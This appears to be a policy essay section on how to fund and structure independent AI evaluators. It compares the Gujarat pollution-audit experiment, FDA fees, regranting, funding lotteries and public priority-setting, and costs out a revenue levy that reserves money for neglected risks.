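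Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The new rules lasted two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
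4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, many of them only just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher readings under the new ones, so the improvement came from changed behaviour and not just from a different choice of auditors.

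Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose them. They also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. The central pool held money that the researchers had raised for the study, so nobody tested whether plants would pay a levy or fight it in court.

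Parts of the package would be hard to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model for deception, and choosing at random among three of them would change little. The repeat readings worked because both teams measured the same pollutants in the same way. AI evaluators often have no agreed procedure, so two honest teams can get different answers, as the laboratory and computer-based biology trials did. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team could penalise whichever team had the better method.

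A pooled fund would also leave developers in control of access to their models. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test its next model, which may tempt them to soften what they publish about the current one. Guaranteeing an evaluator's fee doesn't remove that temptation unless the law also guarantees access.

### What drug companies pay their regulator

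Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, American drug companies have paid the FDA fees that help fund its review of their clinical trials. A company that dislikes its reviewers cannot take the drug to a rival agency, and the FDA makes the final decision.

The fees give the industry a different kind of leverage. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates review deadlines and other goals with the companies. Because the FDA relies on the fees for salaries, it has a reason to keep those talks friendly, although it also answers to Congress and the public.

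The fees barely change which questions researchers ask, because they pay for reviewing trials that companies have already chosen to run. If no company expects to profit from a treatment, nobody applies and the FDA has nothing to review. Reiss and Kitcher were still writing about the neglect of malaria and tuberculosis 17 years after the fees began. The fees were never meant to fix that neglect, and a levy that only paid for checks on developers' own safety claims would not fix the equivalent neglect of some AI risks.

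The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects people, is a closer model for funding research. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor vehicle industry jointly fund it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. Car makers thus help pay for studies of harm from their own products without choosing who carries them out. The institute covers only air pollution, so an AI version would work best with a much broader mandate.

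### Honest findings on a narrow agenda

Gujarat's regulations fixed the list of pollutants that auditors measured, such as sulphur dioxide and suspended particles. An honest auditor would report those correctly but miss a poisonous chemical that was not on the list. The experiment reduced bias in the results, but it did not change which pollutants auditors measured and was not designed to.

A pooled fund for AI could have the same limitation. Suppose it pays for 100 evaluations a year and its rules limit them to biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. With random assignment and good checks, all 100 reports might be accurate, but none would cover emotional dependence or the pay of data workers. The fund could even widen the gap, because steady money would draw students and new organisations to the listed risks.

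Whoever writes the list of approved evaluation methods therefore influences the agenda more than whoever picks the evaluators. The fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would select and pay evaluators itself, but it would develop its list with input from industry, academia and non-profits. Developers know a great deal about testing their models, so excluding them would be wasteful, but their advice could tilt the list towards tests they already run.

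Even evaluators with no wish to please anyone may drift towards what is easy to measure. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit systems in fields from finance to health, includes the examples of Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue. Critics accused all three of concentrating on fairness while diverting attention from problems that are harder to define, such as privacy, misinformation and whether the product works. A fund that paid a flat fee for each completed evaluation would reward the same habit.

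Brundage and colleagues see insurers as promising funders because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, which is a good reason to trust its tests of the risks it covers. But insurers have much less reason to fund tests of harms that never lead to a claim, such as a gradual loss of skill, or of catastrophes too large for any insurer to pay out on.

Public bodies also leave gaps in what they measure. For years, NIST regularly tested facial recognition systems without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it began doing so only after an outside audit called Gender Shades. NIST then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The outside researchers could do their audit without NIST making the question a priority, but they needed time and money.

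### Public grants, regranters and lotteries

Public grants pay for such work with tax money. Officials usually set broad priorities, researchers propose projects, and other experts judge the proposals. The sums can be large for this field. Brundage and colleagues put AISI's annual funding at £66 million.

But a government can narrow its agenda, as the British and American governments did in 2025. Open competitions run by an ordinary science agency offer more protection than an institute with a fixed mandate, because applicants can suggest risks that officials haven't considered. Grants from several countries would be safer still, because researchers elsewhere could continue if one government lost interest in a risk, as stem-cell research continued abroad after President Bush's restrictions.

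In regranting, a donor gives budgets to several people, who each make grants without asking the donor to approve the topic. Suppose each of ten regranters has a 20% chance of funding work on some neglected risk. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 89%. If they all follow the same adviser, the chance is still 20%. A donor who recruits ten like-minded friends may therefore gain very little, so how regranters are chosen is more important than how many there are.

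Regranting does not make the money more independent of its source. The FTX Future Fund used regranters in 2022, and their range of opinions did not protect grantees when the fund collapsed. Small budgets also limit what regranters can support. If 50 regranters share $10 million equally, each has $200,000, about a tenth of the cost of the Cambridge biology trial. Regranters are better suited to funding pilot studies, which a larger funder can then expand.

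In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak or dangerous proposals and the funder picks winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this method for some exploratory grants since 2013. The draw stops the funder from favouring familiar people at the last stage, when reviewers often have little basis for ranking one sound proposal above another. Random funding also seemed to counteract a company's influence in the simulation by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto.

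A lottery, however, reproduces whatever mix of topics the applicants bring. Suppose 80 sound proposals are about hacking and 20 are about dependence on chatbots, and the funder can afford ten. On average the draw will pick eight on hacking and two on dependence, and about one time in ten it will pick none on dependence. Years of earlier funding may have produced that 80–20 split. A separate draw for each topic would fix this, but somebody would have to decide how many grants each topic gets.

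### Letting the public set priorities

The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation founded in 2004, brings together patients, carers and clinicians to decide which questions about a medical condition deserve research. They collect questions through a survey, remove those that research has already answered, and shorten the list. At a final workshop, they agree on the ten most important.

A version for AI might bring together chatbot users, parents, teachers, data labellers, welfare claimants and security specialists. Any patron could pay for the exercise and then issue a funding call based on the result. The patron would no longer write the list of topics, and researchers would have less reason to guess what its staff wanted to hear. The exercise would also be a practical way to estimate the informed-public baseline, which is mostly guesswork so far.

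The method suits some AI risks much better than others. Patients know what living with their disease is like, and data labellers know what their job pays, but nobody has lived through losing control of an advanced AI system. Participants would have to rely on experts to assess that risk, and the experts would bring their own views about which dangers are real. A panel might also rank some harms highly just because they are familiar. Letting one such list govern all the money would therefore be unwise.

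The alliance does not fund research itself, and a funder can ignore its lists. That would be harder under a rule requiring the funder to either support each of the top ten questions or publish its reasons for declining.

### What a levy would pay for

A 0.1% levy on revenue illustrates what these arrangements could cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), and OpenAI's was about $10 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). The levy would raise $17 million from Anthropic and about $10 million from OpenAI for the quarter.

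| | Per quarter | Per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 million | $68 million |
| OpenAI | $10 million | $40 million |
| Total | $27 million | $108 million |
| A fifth, reserved for unmeasured risks | $5.4 million | $21.6 million |

The companies could afford it. Anthropic would pay about a third of what it expects to invest each year in its evaluation partnership with Accenture. The proposal in Tech Policy Press is on a similar scale, at 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million for each of the top companies in 2025.

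A levy of $108 million a year would be a lot of money for evaluators but would not transform the field. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In October, METR estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would use over $10 million in computing credits. A year's levy would buy at most ten such investigations, with hardly anything left for salaries.

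Much of the money spent on credits could go back to the developers, because evaluators would often be paying to run the developers' own models. Requiring developers to supply the credits free, in addition to paying the levy, would make more sense. METR already receives free tokens, but companies provide them voluntarily and could stop. If the law required free credits, the levy could pay for people, laboratories and independent computing power.

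The reserved fifth would barely cover two of METR's investigations, but it could pay for many more studies of the risks it is meant for: 11 trials as expensive as the one in Cambridge, or 72 of the $300,000 studies of people that researchers say they struggle to fund. There may not be enough qualified researchers to do 72 good studies in the first year, so the fund should be able to carry money over and pay for training.

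It should also save in good years, because revenue can change quickly. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, so the same levy would have raised $1.4 million from it instead of $17 million. A sharp fall could leave evaluators short of money when a struggling developer was most tempted to cut corners.

This levy has an effective number of funders of only about 1.9, by the measure used for philanthropic money. That matters less than it would for donations, because neither company could withhold its share or choose what it funded. The number of independent people choosing the topics would be more informative.

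The reserve needs a definition of "unmeasured", and people will dispute any definition. One rule would admit a risk if less than 1% of the evaluations published in the previous two years covered it. Interactions among AI agents would qualify, based on Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers. But a count limited to AI conferences would also admit job losses, which economists already study, and could come close to admitting dangerous capabilities, which developers test heavily and report elsewhere. The fund would therefore also have to count work in other fields and in system cards.

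Applicants would also learn to relabel their work. A team that builds hacking tests could describe the next one as a study of public trust after a cyberattack. Reviewers could catch the obvious cases by asking what a study would measure that existing ones don't. Accepting only risks on a list of neglected ones would be the opposite mistake, because the list would omit any risk that nobody has thought to classify.

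One reasonable compromise is to pay assigned evaluators from four-fifths of the fund to test the risks named in law, and to hold the other fifth in reserve. A public panel could choose the topics for half of the reserve. The other half could be open to proposals on any topic, with a lottery among those that pass review. Different people would then choose the evaluators and the topics, though this would be slower and more complicated than letting one good foundation decide.

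### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is meant to protect evaluators without changing who funds them. It bars developers from exercising organisational or financial control over an evaluator, and it requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, with a checklist to help them.

Bak-Coleman finds AEF-1 weaker than conflict-of-interest rules in other fields, although it runs to about 19 pages and the rules for medical journals take about one. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper, whereas AEF-1's question about employment does not specify a look-back period. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and then received credit in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

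AEF-1 also bars control only by the company under evaluation, so in principle OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic, and vice versa. The evaluators would have to disclose any equity stake. By contrast, two American heart associations that write medical guidelines bar members with ties to a competing product from voting on the recommendations those ties affect. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard does not address the promise of future access, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

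The forum could partly answer this by pointing to the general duty to disclose, which is broader than the checklist. A 48-month period would still be easy to add and hard to argue against. Barring everyone with recent ties would leave few people who know how frontier systems work. Requiring disclosure of all recent ties, and recusal for the closest, seems a sensible balance.

Stricter rules would make evaluations more believable but wouldn't provide money for new ones. An evaluator who met every condition Bak-Coleman wants would still need funding to study data workers.

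### Independent verification organisations

Several American states are creating a new kind of evaluator, the independent verification organisation, a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn this designation but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five such organisations.

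Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund to pay these organisations. Companies would pay in advance, and a separate administrator would check evaluators' expertise, choose among competing bids, and rotate the work to some extent among those who qualify. A company could object to an evaluator only because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of the result. Such a fund might also help satisfy the Illinois statute, which requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies.

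The proposal departs from the Gujarat design by relying more on competitive selection than on random assignment. Competitive selection makes sense when a test of an AI tutor needs people who understand both AI and education. But it also gives the administrator more discretion, and evaluators might tailor their bids to the administrator's taste. As a compromise, the administrator could set a minimum standard for expertise and draw at random from the bidders who meet it.

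Kalkar and colleagues complain that the new laws mostly concern catastrophic risks and frontier models. They want evaluators to cover everyday harms, and the organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Two of the four also organise a project for testing AI in real-world use, which would benefit from this wider remit, but the evidence of uneven coverage does not depend on their claims.

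Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund with a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and open grants for shared methods and new evaluators. Neither is specifically for unmeasured risks. To address narrow coverage, they mainly rely on lawmakers to define the remit, so that evaluators cannot impose their own priorities. Lawmakers are more accountable than evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues themselves say that the Illinois statute and both recent federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks. A fund tied to those laws would still miss most of the gaps, even though it would be independent of developers.

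### Who should build the tests

A wider base could also include more of the people who design evaluations. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, distinguishes four ways to develop a test. A government can develop it alone, work with contractors or give grants to outside organisations, or the AI company can develop the test itself. The paper also proposes nine criteria and a two-step process for finding capable and suitable test developers.

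Criteria for deciding who should build each test would help a pooled fund avoid using the same organisation for everything. A test that requires classified information about weapons probably belongs with a government, whereas a university may be better placed to study students who rely on AI. But the criteria only help once somebody wants the test. Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend public tools, accreditation and help in connecting outside evaluators with AI companies. These would make it easier for newcomers to enter the field, and newcomers are one of the more likely sources of new questions.

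The industry's own approach leaves more decisions about outside testing to the developers. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers engaging outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers are well placed to know when a test would be informative, but this approach also lets them decide when to test, knowing when the results would be embarrassing.

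### The White House deadline

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

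The commitments are part of a voluntary accord, and the companies will hire the auditors themselves, as companies did in Gujarat before the experiment. Kalkar and colleagues, writing before the deadline was announced, criticise the accord for continuing self-regulation and compare it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

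Because of the deadline, six large companies will need auditors at once, which could bring money and people into a small field faster than legislation would. A company under public scrutiny may also choose a strict auditor to reassure its customers. But four weeks is very little time to find an auditor, and the easiest to hire will probably be large consulting firms that already sell services to AI companies.

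The government could still add parts of the Gujarat package later. It could have a second team repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests and move payment into a pool when the first contracts expire. Both changes would be easier if the contracts signed this month are short. Neither would lead the auditors to test for neglected risks unless the standards due in January, or a separate fund, gave them a reason to do so.
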